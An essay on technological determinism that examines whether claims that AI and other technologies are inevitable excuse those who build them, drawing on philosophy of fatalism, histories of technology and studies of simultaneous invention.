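# Technological Determinism: Whether Technologies Are Bound to Be Built, and Whether That Excuses Building Them

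## The claim that technology is inevitable, and the argument built on it

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology follows a course that people do not choose, or shapes society more than society shapes it. Most historians of technology reject it, but the idea that technology follows an unchosen course remains influential in public life. People who build dangerous technologies have often used this idea to defend their work. Their reasoning, called the inevitability argument, is that the technology is coming anyway and no one person, company or country can stop it, so those who build it do no wrong and may even do good by getting there first. The premise that the technology is coming anyway is close to a standard assumption in AI policy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, lists the inevitability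 of AI among the assumptions common in those hearings.

On 6 October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, published an unusually full statement of the argument, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that developers face a false choice between making AI agents that take over entire jobs and making tools that help people do those jobs. In their view, agents will come because they are so much more useful, and developers can decide only whether to hasten them or wait for others to start building them.

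The claim that technology is inevitable rests on the picture of a "tech tree", a chart of which inventions depend on earlier ones. Its proponents say that people discover this tree rather than design it. They cite inventors who independently came up with the same device, and civilizations that developed similar technologies without contact. They therefore compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than to a ship's captain. Barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom.

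Halfway through, the authors narrow their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", because societies appear to have held back others, such as nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that AI qualifies because a machine can in principle perform any task, and a nation that abstains will fall behind. They also argue that tools that assist workers can't compete with full automation. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The authors add that this outcome is desirable because it promises abundance and medical cures, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

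They have a stake in the conclusion. In their launch announcement, *Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they describe a business that makes simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn, put American wages at about $18 trillion a year, and say they hope to see the economy automated as soon as possible. That stake is a reason to check how the parts of their argument fit together, though it doesn't refute the argument.

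### The argument in steps

Without the particulars, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone will build the technology, whatever anyone now decides (the inevitability claim).
2. If I withdraw, another builder will produce the same thing about as soon, so my withdrawal would change nothing that matters (the replaceability claim).
3. What changes nothing that matters is not wrong.
4. Therefore I may build it.

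A bolder version ends with "therefore I should build it, and build it first".

The inevitability and replaceability claims are both factual, and people often confuse them, but neither implies the other. A technology might be certain to arrive within a century even though only one team alive could produce it this decade, in which case that team's withdrawal would matter a great deal. Or five companies might each be ready to take over from any of the others, so that one company's withdrawal would change little, but the technology would still not be inevitable, because all five could stop together. An engineer deciding whether to take a job needs to know whether the replaceability claim is true, while a government deciding whether to seek a treaty needs to know about inevitability.

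The third step is a moral claim, so no amount of historical evidence can establish it. It also does not support the bolder conclusion that people should build the technology. If my building it makes no difference, I have no more reason to build it than not to, apart from the salary. To reach the bolder conclusion, builders must add that their own part makes things better, either because they will be more careful than whoever would replace them or because sooner is better than later. The participation argument relies on greater care, while Mechanize's case is mostly about speed. Both additions imply that the builder makes a difference, which contradicts the modest version. A defender can consistently reply that the harms would have come anyway and that the builder's care is an added benefit. But even if the harms were coming anyway, the builder's joining could have brought them forward, so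 the defender must also show that it did not.

The conclusion can also be meant either to excuse the builder or to justify the building. The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses*, distinguished a justification, which denies that the act was wrong, from an excuse, which denies that the agent was responsible for it. The border is not sharp, and Marcia Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers have found it hard to agree on what the difference is, but the rough version is enough here. "It is a terrible weapon, but somebody was going to make it and you cannot blame me" is an excuse, and one can say it with regret. "It is good that we made it" is a justification, and whoever says it has to defend the result.

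Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to Mechanize's essay, treats its argument from inevitability as an excuse. Drago names the attitude after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved and who is damned before they are born, and says that it leaves people blameless for what they choose to speed up. This is only half fair, because Barnett and his co-authors do offer a justification. They concede that someone could accept that full automation is inevitable and still want to delay it, and they answer that the benefits are worth having early. But they spend little of the essay on this answer. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, observes that the case for inevitability is extensive, while the case for a good outcome is a paragraph and a half of possibilities. Most of the essay therefore supports a claim that, given Mechanize's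 own concession, would not settle what anyone should do.

### What "inevitable" can mean

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley (1971), in *Inevitability in History*, asked what historians could sensibly mean by "inevitable". His example was the claim that the Tet offensive, the surprise attack on South Vietnamese cities in early 1968, made the start of American troop withdrawal inevitable. He concluded that the claim must mean that after the offensive, and because of it, nothing in the power of those who opposed withdrawal would have stopped it. It cannot mean that nothing whatever could have prevented withdrawal, since some freak disaster at home might have. Nor can it mean that the troops would have left no matter what anyone did, since somebody had to want them back, give the orders and arrange the transport.

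On this analysis, an inevitability claim is very strong. Anyone who makes one denies a whole list of statements of the form "if they had done this, it would not have happened", and a single well-established statement on the list refutes the claim. Beardsley added that such statements are hard to establish, so inevitability claims are often difficult to refute as well as to prove. He also observed that speakers tend not to consider drastic measures, and so exaggerate how fixed events are.

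Beardsley's definition distinguishes inevitability from a prediction about what people will choose. In the Senate hearings, Richard Blumenthal made such a prediction when he said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." For the failure of a pause to be inevitable in Beardsley's sense, it would have to fail even if the people with the power to impose one, including senators like Blumenthal, tried to do so. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find the same distinction among those who expect AI to transform society. Some, such as the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, held that the transformation was certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond that of humans) being feasible at all. He called both conditions likely, but something likely can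 become less likely when people work against it.

People who use "inevitable" to mean "certain" may still be making different claims. The safest is that someone will build the technology *eventually*, which no amount of waiting can refute because it sets no date. Drago complains that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable for a related reason: if a society goes without some technology, the position's defenders can always say that the technology's advantage was not decisive. He is right if they judge the advantage only after seeing whether the society adopted the technology. But if they say beforehand that the advantage is decisive, as Barnett and colleagues do for AI, then a society that saw the advantage and still permanently refused the technology would count against them.

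But the builder's excuse requires that the technology would arrive soon anyway, not just eventually. Beardsley thought that nobody could have prevented the withdrawal completely, but he could see how it might have started later or gone more slowly. Suppose an official in 1968 had reasoned that the troops would come home in the end, so keeping them there another five years would make no difference. He might be right that they would come home, but his conclusion would be absurd, because people would die as a result of the delay. Delay can also be useful, since if a dangerous technology is certain to arrive, having twenty years to prepare for it may be worth more than any other available measure. Barnett and his co-authors say that attempts to steer technology will "only delay the inevitable", as if delay hardly mattered. But they argue for haste because cures could lengthen the lives of billions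 of people now living, and if timing matters that much for the benefits, it matters for the risks too.

A third meaning concerns the *form* a technology takes. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) deny that AI has an inner logic favouring the replacement of workers, and call that assumption an implicit technological determinism. They imagine a world in which open-source software never existed. Developers there would have had no public record of how programmers work, and would have trained coding agents to output machine code that no human can read. Unger and Narayanan think software engineers would have experienced such agents as replacements, whereas agents that write readable code amplify what an engineer can do. The same broad capability could therefore have taken either form, depending on what data was available. Barnett and colleagues would answer that competition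 weeds out the less efficient form in the long run. They may be right, but that is a claim about markets and costs, and the general advance of AI does not settle it. Even Ray Kurzweil, a strong determinist, holds that individual technologies level off and that only their succession keeps accelerating, so his theory could be right about overall progress without predicting which designs will succeed.

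The last claim is that someone will build the technology whatever we do. Whether this is true depends on who "we" are. It is often true if "we" means one engineer, less obviously true if it means a large company, and nearly always false if it means every government and company at once, because then nobody is left to build it.

### Causes, fate and the idle argument

Two old philosophical doctrines, determinism and fatalism, resemble the inevitability claim and make it seem more authoritative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes determinism, roughly, as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. Fatalism holds that some or all events are destined to occur no matter what we do. A world could run on deterministic laws without anything in it being fated in this sense. Determinism doesn't help builders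 in particular, because if the state of the world in 1900 fixed that a company would train a certain model, it also fixed whether a parliament would ban it. Fatalism would support their case, because it denies that the outcome depends on what anyone chooses. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, remarks that the view that things will be as they will be, whatever we think or do, is on the face of it barely coherent.

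The Stoics believed in fate, and their ancient critics challenged them with a puzzle known as the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, calling one won't change that. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus a Source for Chrysippus’ Reply to the Idle Argument?*, explains that the argument treats the doctor as unnecessary if you are fated to recover and insufficient if you are not. Calling a doctor is worthwhile only if you would recover with one but not without one.

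Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that you may be fated to recover *as a result of* seeing the doctor. Some events are "co-fated" with the acts that bring them about. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it does not follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Nor does it follow that the wrestler Milo, if fated to wrestle at Olympia, will do so with or without an opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism judges this reply exactly right as an answer to the idle argument, but leaves open whether fatalism causes other difficulties for people deciding what to do. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the argument as a genuine objection to the Stoic position.

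Technologies are co-fated if anything is, because a reactor or a language model exists only if people decide to make one. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen made the modern version of this point about revolution. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) reports his view that if the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is inevitable because of what rational people are bound to do, not in spite of it. A critic in Left Voice quotes the same passage and mistakenly calls it fatalist. Fatalism is the view that the revolution would happen even if those people did nothing.

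Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize can call automation inevitable and still hire engineers to work on it without contradicting themselves, because such hiring may be part of how automation inevitably comes about. Drago repeats a popular criticism of them when he writes that people who truly believed their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. He points to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. This is the idle argument again, and it fails because a revolution can be inevitable and still depend on people writing pamphlets.

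They have to drop their statement that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now" once they accept that the outcome depends on people's decisions. They are left with a prediction about how engineers, investors and governments will choose. The engineer reading the job advertisement is one of the people whose choices they are predicting, and the prediction that this engineer will probably accept the job is not a reason to accept it.

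The inevitability argument is strongest in cases that Chrysippus's reply does not cover. Suppose a second doctor lives next door and would come just as quickly. Then the patient recovers whether or not the first doctor goes, and the first may fairly say that staying in bed did the patient no harm. David Sedley, whom Ferreira discusses, reads Chrysippus in a similar way. Chrysippus gave "Socrates will die on that day" as an example of something fixed whatever Socrates does, and Sedley suggests that several routes led to the same date. If Socrates had escaped from prison, he might have fallen ill in flight and died on the same day he drank the hemlock. Susanne Bobzien, a historian of Stoicism, objects that this reading again allows the naive fatalist's excuses.

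Ferreira's solution is useful well beyond Stoicism. Perhaps an event will happen "whatever you do" only if it is described very generally, and this stops being true as the description gets more exact. Somebody may someday automate office work even if any given company withdraws, but a company that withdraws will not release a particular system next spring with particular safeguards.

### What kind of evidence would settle each step

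To claim that a technology is inevitable is to claim that no one can prevent it. The most direct evidence against this is a feasible technology that someone had reason to want but people left unbuilt, and how long they left it unbuilt matters as much as the fact that they did. Independent inventions bear more on replaceability, which is whether someone else would have built the technology if its inventor had not. They show that there was often another person who could, and the interval between the first inventor and the next indicates how long the wait would have been. Even a short interval can mislead if the second inventor was hurrying only because the first was. Checking for this requires knowing how rivals respond to each other, which formal models of races can help to work out, and what the builders knew about their rivals at the time, which their letters and minutes sometimes record.

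Studying whether a technology is inevitable includes measuring whether people believe it is. Fisher and Severini argue that expecting a transformative technology creates pressure to develop it before others do. If so, experiments and surveys on how people act after hearing that a technology is inevitable are evidence about whether it is.

None of this affects the premise that an act is not wrong if it changes nothing. Philosophers test that premise on cases in which everyone agrees about the facts, including that someone else was ready to do the same thing. The bolder conclusion, that careful people should join in order to do the work better, can also be tested against history, by checking whether such people stayed careful after they joined and whether their joining made everyone else go faster.

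## Theories of why technology might follow a fixed course

If a technology is coming whatever anyone decides, something must make the separate decisions of millions of people lead to the same result. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms, and some would give the technology's builders a much better excuse than others.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted theories of technological determinism into three kinds in an essay for the collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). In law-based theories, which he called "nomological", technology develops by a logic of its own and society has to follow. In norm-based theories, technology develops unchecked because people have stopped judging it by anything except efficiency and profit. In theories of unintended consequences, people choose their technologies deliberately but can't foresee the effects. Bimber thought that only law-based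 theories counted as determinism. They are also the only ones that would directly support the claim that technologies are bound to be built, because norms can change, and a society that fails to foresee a technology's effects may still have been free to refuse it.

### Technical sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". In his view, no society could reach the steam mill without first passing through the age of the hand mill, or nuclear power without first living with electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. Separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology seldom leaps ahead. For example, nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict, in general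 terms, what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. Heilbroner said this evidence made his thesis plausible but did not prove it.

He also gave two reasons why a fixed sequence should exist. People can't build what nobody yet understands or what their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria made a toy steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that did useful work needed large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit piston to cylinder. Many other industries must also be able to adapt, which takes specialised trades and a large stock of capital. On this view, Charles Babbage's calculating machine failed because he designed it too soon.

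These constraints explain the order in which technologies appear, but not why anyone has to take the next step. The ability to cast large cylinders made the steam mill possible but didn't oblige anyone to build one. Heilbroner recognized this and limited his claim to societies that want to develop productive technology. He noted that some peoples of New Guinea still used stone tools in his own day. His argument therefore gives some support to the replaceability claim, since many people can take the same step once the prerequisites exist, but much less to the inevitability claim.

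Heilbroner, whom determinists often cite, concluded that determinism was the problem of one historical period, in which market economies had released technical change while the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

### Efficiency that feeds on itself

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, thought that choice had disappeared. In *The Technological Society*, which appeared in English in 1964, he used "technique" for any rationally calculated method, including propaganda and office administration as well as machinery. He argued that once people have measured the results of two methods, they no more choose between them than they choose whether four is greater than three. In his account, technique then spreads to activities that had previously run on custom or personal skill.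 Anyone who keeps to traditional or moral methods, he thought, will lose to competitors who use technical ones.

Technique also grows by building on itself. Thousands of people make small improvements, and each new technique can be combined with existing ones. The number of possible combinations rises faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Ellul drew two laws from this: technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically.

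The 190 pairs are only combinations that people could try. Somebody still has to pick which ones to work on and find the money. Ellul's comparison with numbers has a similar gap, because the fact that four is greater than three settles a choice only after people have agreed what to count. He writes that industrialists concentrated their factories as far as they could, then began to disperse them because they had found concentration inefficient "from another point of view". But if the answer depends on the point of view, people still have to choose what to be efficient at.

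One of Ellul's forecasts also went wrong. He endorsed the Marxist argument that technical progress would crush capitalism, which could not absorb it, but capitalism outlived the Soviet Union. He pointed to firms that bought patents to keep new machines out of use, and reported that communism claimed to let technique develop freely.

Ellul did not think that this compulsion was a law of nature. He believed that people before the eighteenth century chose among techniques for many reasons. Swiss smiths of the sixteenth century, for example, made the great sword in at least nine forms, largely for looks. In his account, people later came to question everything except technical progress. For reasons like these, Dotson (2015) argues in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* that critics have wrongly treated Ellul as a law-based determinist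 when his theory is norm-based. That seems right about Ellul's account of how people inside a technical society think. But his claim that those who resist will lose to those who don't is a separate argument, and it would hold even if everyone except one strong rival returned to the old norms.

### Drift and momentum

The political theorist Langdon Winner agreed with Ellul that nobody controlled technology, but he did not think it was heading anywhere in particular. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he suggested replacing the word "determinism" with "technological drift". People adopt many innovations, each for narrow reasons, and the innovations interact in ways that nobody planned.

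Winner's best illustration comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders found they could do the annual roundup in a single operation with snowmobiles, so they stopped staying with their animals through the winter, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. The machines also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding. The community had been highly equal, but it very quickly became unequal.

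The Skolts chose the snowmobile but not its effects, which makes this a case of unintended consequences in Bimber's sense. The case lends almost no support to the inevitability claim, because a builder who says that a technology is coming anyway claims to know where society is going, and a drifting society doesn't know that. Drift does help explain why people so rarely refuse a technology. Those it will harm can't organise against it until they see the harm, and by then everyone else depends on it.

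Winner also collected statements by scientists who felt that they had no choice. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in 1947 that suppressing the new field would only hand it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". This is an early version of the participation argument. Winner did not conclude that these scientists were right. He wrote that what Ellul called self-augmentation was the work of thousands of people acting on some of their most cherished beliefs, and he denied that it made any outcome inevitable in an absolute sense.

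The historian Thomas Hughes argued that society shapes a technology while it is young, but that a technology that has grown into a large system, with its own factories, experts and customers, increasingly shapes society. He called this "technological momentum". One of his early cases was the German chemical industry. Engineers at BASF had learned to make ammonia at high pressure, and after the First World War the firm needed other uses for its expensive plant and specialised staff. It moved on to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. By 1933 the petrol venture needed a protected market, and the new Nazi government was willing to provide one.

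Momentum is a good reason to expect that an electricity grid will still be there in ten years, but it is hardly any reason to think that someone is bound to build a system that doesn't exist yet, because on Hughes's theory that is when people have the most control. It also weakens the earliest builders' excuse, since they can still choose, and their work creates the momentum that later builders will say leaves them no choice.

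### Selection by competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe complained in 2015 that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, and he set out to give it a respectable mechanism. He called this mechanism "military-economic adaptationism". It works in four steps:

1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves around them.
2. Some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war.
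3. Stronger societies conquer weaker ones or take their trade, and some of the weaker ones copy the stronger to avoid this.
4. Over time the choices that survive are those that help in competition, whatever people would have preferred.

Under competition, a ruler can understand exactly what a weapon will do, hate the idea, and adopt it anyway because a neighbour is about to. This account doesn't require anyone to value efficiency above all else or to overlook consequences. Of these mechanisms, competition best supports the claim of inevitability. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize rely on it when they argue that a nation that abstains from AI will fall behind.

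Dafoe's mechanism is closest to a law-based theory in Bimber's scheme, though the law concerns rivalry rather than machines. It holds only if the technology gives a large advantage, the rivals are in contact and cannot agree to hold back together, and the losers lose soon enough for it to matter. Dafoe treated the mechanism as a special case of a broader theory he called "sociotechnical selectionism", in which something always selects among the possible designs and practices. Where military and economic pressure is weak, the selection may come from customers, regulators or fashion instead. The broader theory is therefore compatible with the view that technology is open to choice.

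### The bicycle and the case for choice

The case against determinism comes largely from sociologists and historians who have studied how particular devices took shape. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) borrowed from the sociology of science the rule that true and false beliefs must be explained in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist explaining why physicists accepted X-rays and rejected N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that turned out not to exist, cannot answer that X-rays were real. Likewise, a historian of technology cannot say that a design won because it worked better, since what people counted as "better" is part of what the historian has to explain.

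Their main example was the bicycle. The leading design of the 1870s was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, which had a very high front wheel. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the groups relevant to its history as the manufacturers, the young athletic men who rode it, women cyclists, and "anti-cyclists", who disliked cycling altogether. These groups in effect saw different machines. To the young men, who were well off and wanted sport, the Ordinary was fast and exciting. To women, who had previously had to make do with tricycles, it was dangerous and unsuitable. *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes on the case, reports that safety and stability were central concerns for women, while others thought it improper for a woman to ride a high-wheeler at all.

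*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* explains that many designs existed side by side, all with an equal claim to be called bicycles. Pinch and Bijker wanted to know how one of them became *the* bicycle. In their method, the researcher first shows that different groups understood the device differently, then finds out how the disagreement ended, and finally connects that resolution to the wider society.

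The air-filled tyre shows how a disagreement could end. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration on low-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists didn't consider vibration a problem, and many people mocked the fat tyres as ugly. Then racers began to win on them. The tyre had not changed, but sporting cyclists now saw it as the answer to a different problem, how to go faster. By the end of the 1890s the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres had become the standard design.

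This is strong evidence against Ellul's view that technical choices are automatic. Before anyone could measure which bicycle was best, people had to settle whether it was for racing or for getting about safely, and they disagreed. But the way the dispute ended is a problem for Pinch and Bijker. People stopped laughing at air tyres because the tyres were faster on a racetrack, a fact that no social group had negotiated. The case shows that designers had other options for about twenty years, but not that people today might as easily be riding penny-farthings. To support that claim, one would want to find a country where penny-farthings are still the usual bicycle.

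Related work on the "social shaping" of technology studies how choices set the direction of innovation. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman's 1985 collection on the subject included Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of the refrigerator. At first, American households could buy either gas refrigerators, which were silent and had few moving parts to break, or electric ones, which had a motor. Cowan argued that the gas refrigerator was a good machine but lost because General Electric and other large companies could spend far more on developing and advertising the electric kind.

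Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, find that Pinch and Bijker's approach leaves out money and power of this sort. On their account, technology looks less open than the bicycle story suggests, because a few rich firms may settle the matter before most groups have had a say. But the firms still made a choice, so the criticism doesn't support the claim that nobody chose.

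### Whether both sides can be right

Dafoe argues that each side of this dispute is right at its own scale. Historians who study one device over a decade or two find arguments, accidents and abandoned alternatives, while those who compare whole civilisations over centuries find farming, metalworking and then engines. For example, it was undecided for years whether American kitchens would have gas or electric refrigerators, but it is hard to imagine a rich industrial country that never got mechanical refrigeration.

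Interchangeable parts are a harder test of selection by competition, because parts that fit any weapon of the same model matter in war. Heilbroner recounts that the system appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed to take root in either for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States because of government support, expensive labour and the absence of guild traditions. France and Britain were military rivals at the time, so competition ought to have worked well, yet both neglected the system. Britain bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield in the 1850s, so competition did lead it to the expected result, but roughly half a century late.

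*Water Above the Ocean*, Keller's reply to Mechanize, uses the Amish as a counterexample, since they do without much of modern technology in the middle of the United States. But the Amish can abstain without being conquered because the country around them has a modern army and economy. Their example shows that a small group can refuse technology under someone else's protection, but not whether a great power could.

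Dafoe's compromise is open to the same complaint that Drago made about Mechanize's position. A determinist can defend it against almost any counterexample by moving to a larger scale, unless the prediction specified a capability, a place and a date beforehand.

Even if the compromise is correct, it does little to support an individual builder's excuse, which concerns one system made by one company in one year. Dafoe grants that the constructivists may have the better account at that scale.

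### What arrives in the end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) puts forward the most exact version of the large-scale claim, the "technological completion conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argues that even if researchers avoid a technology, general progress keeps improving their instruments and understanding until they either reach the same capability by another route or find that the neglected technology has become so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

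The escape clause covers a civilisation that collapses or gives up research altogether, but not one that bans a single technology and carries on with the rest. If such a ban lasted for ever, the conjecture would be false. Bostrom lists this as one of two ways it could fail. The other is that some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried.

The conjecture therefore amounts to a prediction that no selective ban on an important capability can last forever. There is a serious reason for it, which is that a ban may have to stop only large national programmes at first, but small laboratories fifty years later. However, general progress can also make violations easier to detect, and Bostrom doesn't compare the two effects in his argument.

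Bostrom's conjecture sets no dates and concerns capabilities rather than particular devices. Obtaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. He accepts that the order in which technologies arrive, and the laws and institutions in place when they do, may greatly affect what happens. He also allows that if history were rerun, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only a slow accumulation of inventions.

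Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, defended a looser version in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He compared technology with biological evolution, in which eyes and wings have appeared repeatedly in unrelated lineages. In the same way, he argued, broad kinds of technology, such as the telephone, are bound to appear once their precursors exist, while chance and human choice settle particulars such as the design of a handset. Much of Kelly's evidence consists of inventions that several people made independently, so his version depends on how much such coincidences can prove.

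### The 2025 exchange on agency

Keller, a critic of Barnett and colleagues, agrees with the determinism in their essay on the inevitability of automation. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller argues that the way people produce things largely shapes the society they live in. Rice farmers need shared irrigation and have to agree on when to drain their fields, while a family can grow wheat by itself. Ploughing rewards physical strength, whereas women could do more of the valuable work in societies that farmed with hoes, and those societies became less patriarchal.

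Keller sees this as a reason to worry about AI. Governments that live off natural resources tend to care more about controlling those resources than about treating their citizens well, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour would be in much the same position.

Keller also uses Mechanize's image of a stream running into a valley to argue against it. Some water sits in mountain lakes instead of the ocean, and some has been frozen for more than a million years. More important, there may be several routes to the same end. Keller thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but the United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia became independent gradually, and in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

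The glacier example shows that delay is sometimes possible, but not whether AI can be delayed. The comparison between colonies is more useful because it shows that even if the end was fixed, what people suffered on the way differed enormously. Keller isn't arguing for a halt. The essay opposes a unilateral pause by the United States and counts the lives that would be lost through delay, for instance by keeping self-driving cars off the road. Keller objects to people who speed the process up posing as "innocent agents of gravity".

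Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, challenged the determinism itself. He conceded that humanity is not currently very coordinated, but wrote that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that this could change. He thought that the trend was towards more deliberate action, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop.

This is an objection to the strongest of the mechanisms, since competition compels a society to build a technology only while its rivals can't agree to hold back. If the major powers could make and enforce such an agreement, none of them would lose by abstaining. However, Kulveit asserted the trend without giving much evidence for it. He described a race between people building tools for coordination and people building technology that would make human labour worthless. The tools for coordination may come too late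 if the other technology arrives first.

Kulveit also quoted a 2023 comment by Barnett about how humans might gradually lose control to AI. Barnett had called that outcome very bad but thought that people might use AI to foresee it and work out how to soften it, though they might fail. Barnett replied that he still largely agreed with the comment but had worded it poorly, because he objected to AIs seizing power by force, not to humans handing it over peacefully. That answers the charge that he had changed his mind about whether the outcome would be bad. But in the comment Barnett had also assumed that people who foresaw the outcome might be able to change it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the future of AI is already written.

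## What simultaneous discovery and rapid imitation show

Kevin Kelly, Robert Heilbroner and the founders of Mechanize rely on cases of independent invention. How much these cases can reassure a builder depends on how far apart in time the inventions were and whether they were the same thing.

### The counts

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* lists 148 of them, including the calculus, drawn from histories of science and engineering. The sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases in 1961, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

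The dates of these discoveries give determinists less support. Only about a fifth of Merton's cases fell within a single year, and in about a third the discoverers were a decade or more apart. Merton counted a discovery as a "multiple" even if the second scientist unknowingly repeated something found years before. That definition is useful for studying whether science depends on particular people, but a ten-year gap doesn't support a builder's claim that someone else would build the same thing *about as soon*.

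In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Mark Lemley extended the claim to famous patents, arguing that nearly all important inventions, including "pioneering" ones, have several independent inventors. He called an invention pioneering if it created a new market, opened opportunities in several existing markets or made current technology obsolete. He cited a history that names eight inventors of the steamboat. People remember Robert Fulton, but his patent came decades after other people's claims.

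Lemley also cited figures showing that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who came up with the invention independently, not against copiers. But these lawsuits are a skewed sample of inventions, because patent holders sue only when someone else is using the invention, so an invention that nobody else made never reaches court.

Howells and Katznelson disputed Lemley's facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (IPWatchdog, 2011). In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley stood by his claim that famous inventors made important but incremental contributions, often at about the same time as less famous inventors. *Do simultaneous inventors benefit society equally?* (IPBiz, 2016) raises a different objection, that Lemley treats simultaneous inventors as interchangeable although their inventions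 differed.

The IPBiz objection is more damaging, because describing inventions more vaguely produces more apparent coincidences. By Lemley's own account, Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better as a filament in a bulb that others had developed. He had many equals if the invention is "electric light", but far fewer if it is a bulb with that filament.

Lemley's history also suggests that it mattered who was first, even when others were close behind. He says the Wrights' lawsuits held back better aircraft by more than a decade, and that Watt's patents pushed rivals towards a different kind of steam engine, which turned out to be the practical one.

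Some of the evidence supports determinism about AI. Clancy reviews more recent research in *How common is independent discovery?* and finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less common for others. Lemley suggests several reasons why inventors come up with the same thing at about the same time: many people see the same demand, a component suddenly gets cheaper, or everyone can read the same research. All of these apply to AI. But he also suggests that inventors hurry because they fear losing a patent to a rival, in which case each might have been slower without the competition.

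### Three famous pairs

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize offer three pairs of inventors as examples, and the first is a very strong case. Charles Martin Hall, in Ohio, made aluminium in February 1886 by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Paul Héroult applied for a French patent on the same method that April, so if Hall had given up, the world would have waited perhaps two months longer for it. Both men had only just acquired the means, because dynamos had recently made large electric currents cheap.

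The jet engine is a less clear case of simultaneous invention. Barnett and colleagues put the first runs of Hans von Ohain's engine and Frank Whittle's a month apart, in March and April 1937. But Whittle had applied for a patent in January 1930, and the British Air Ministry was not interested enough to keep it secret. He let it lapse in 1935 when the ministry would not pay the £5 renewal fee. The first flights were 21 months apart, in August 1939 and May 1941. The gap between the two inventors therefore ranges from a month to several years, depending on which event counts as the invention. Whittle's patent had also been public for several years by 1937, so it is hard to establish that the two inventions were completely independent.

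On the same day, 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a telephone patent and Elisha Gray filed a caveat, a notice that he was working on an invention he had not finished. Bell had not yet got his telephone to work. When it first carried an intelligible sentence, that March, he was using a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's caveat. Historians still argue over whether he had found out what the caveat contained. If he had, this was partly a case of copying rather than independent discovery.

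Barnett and colleagues also quote Merton's claim that independent multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern" in science. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) put the "inevitability" of discovery in quotation marks and said that it "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists, and how good, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

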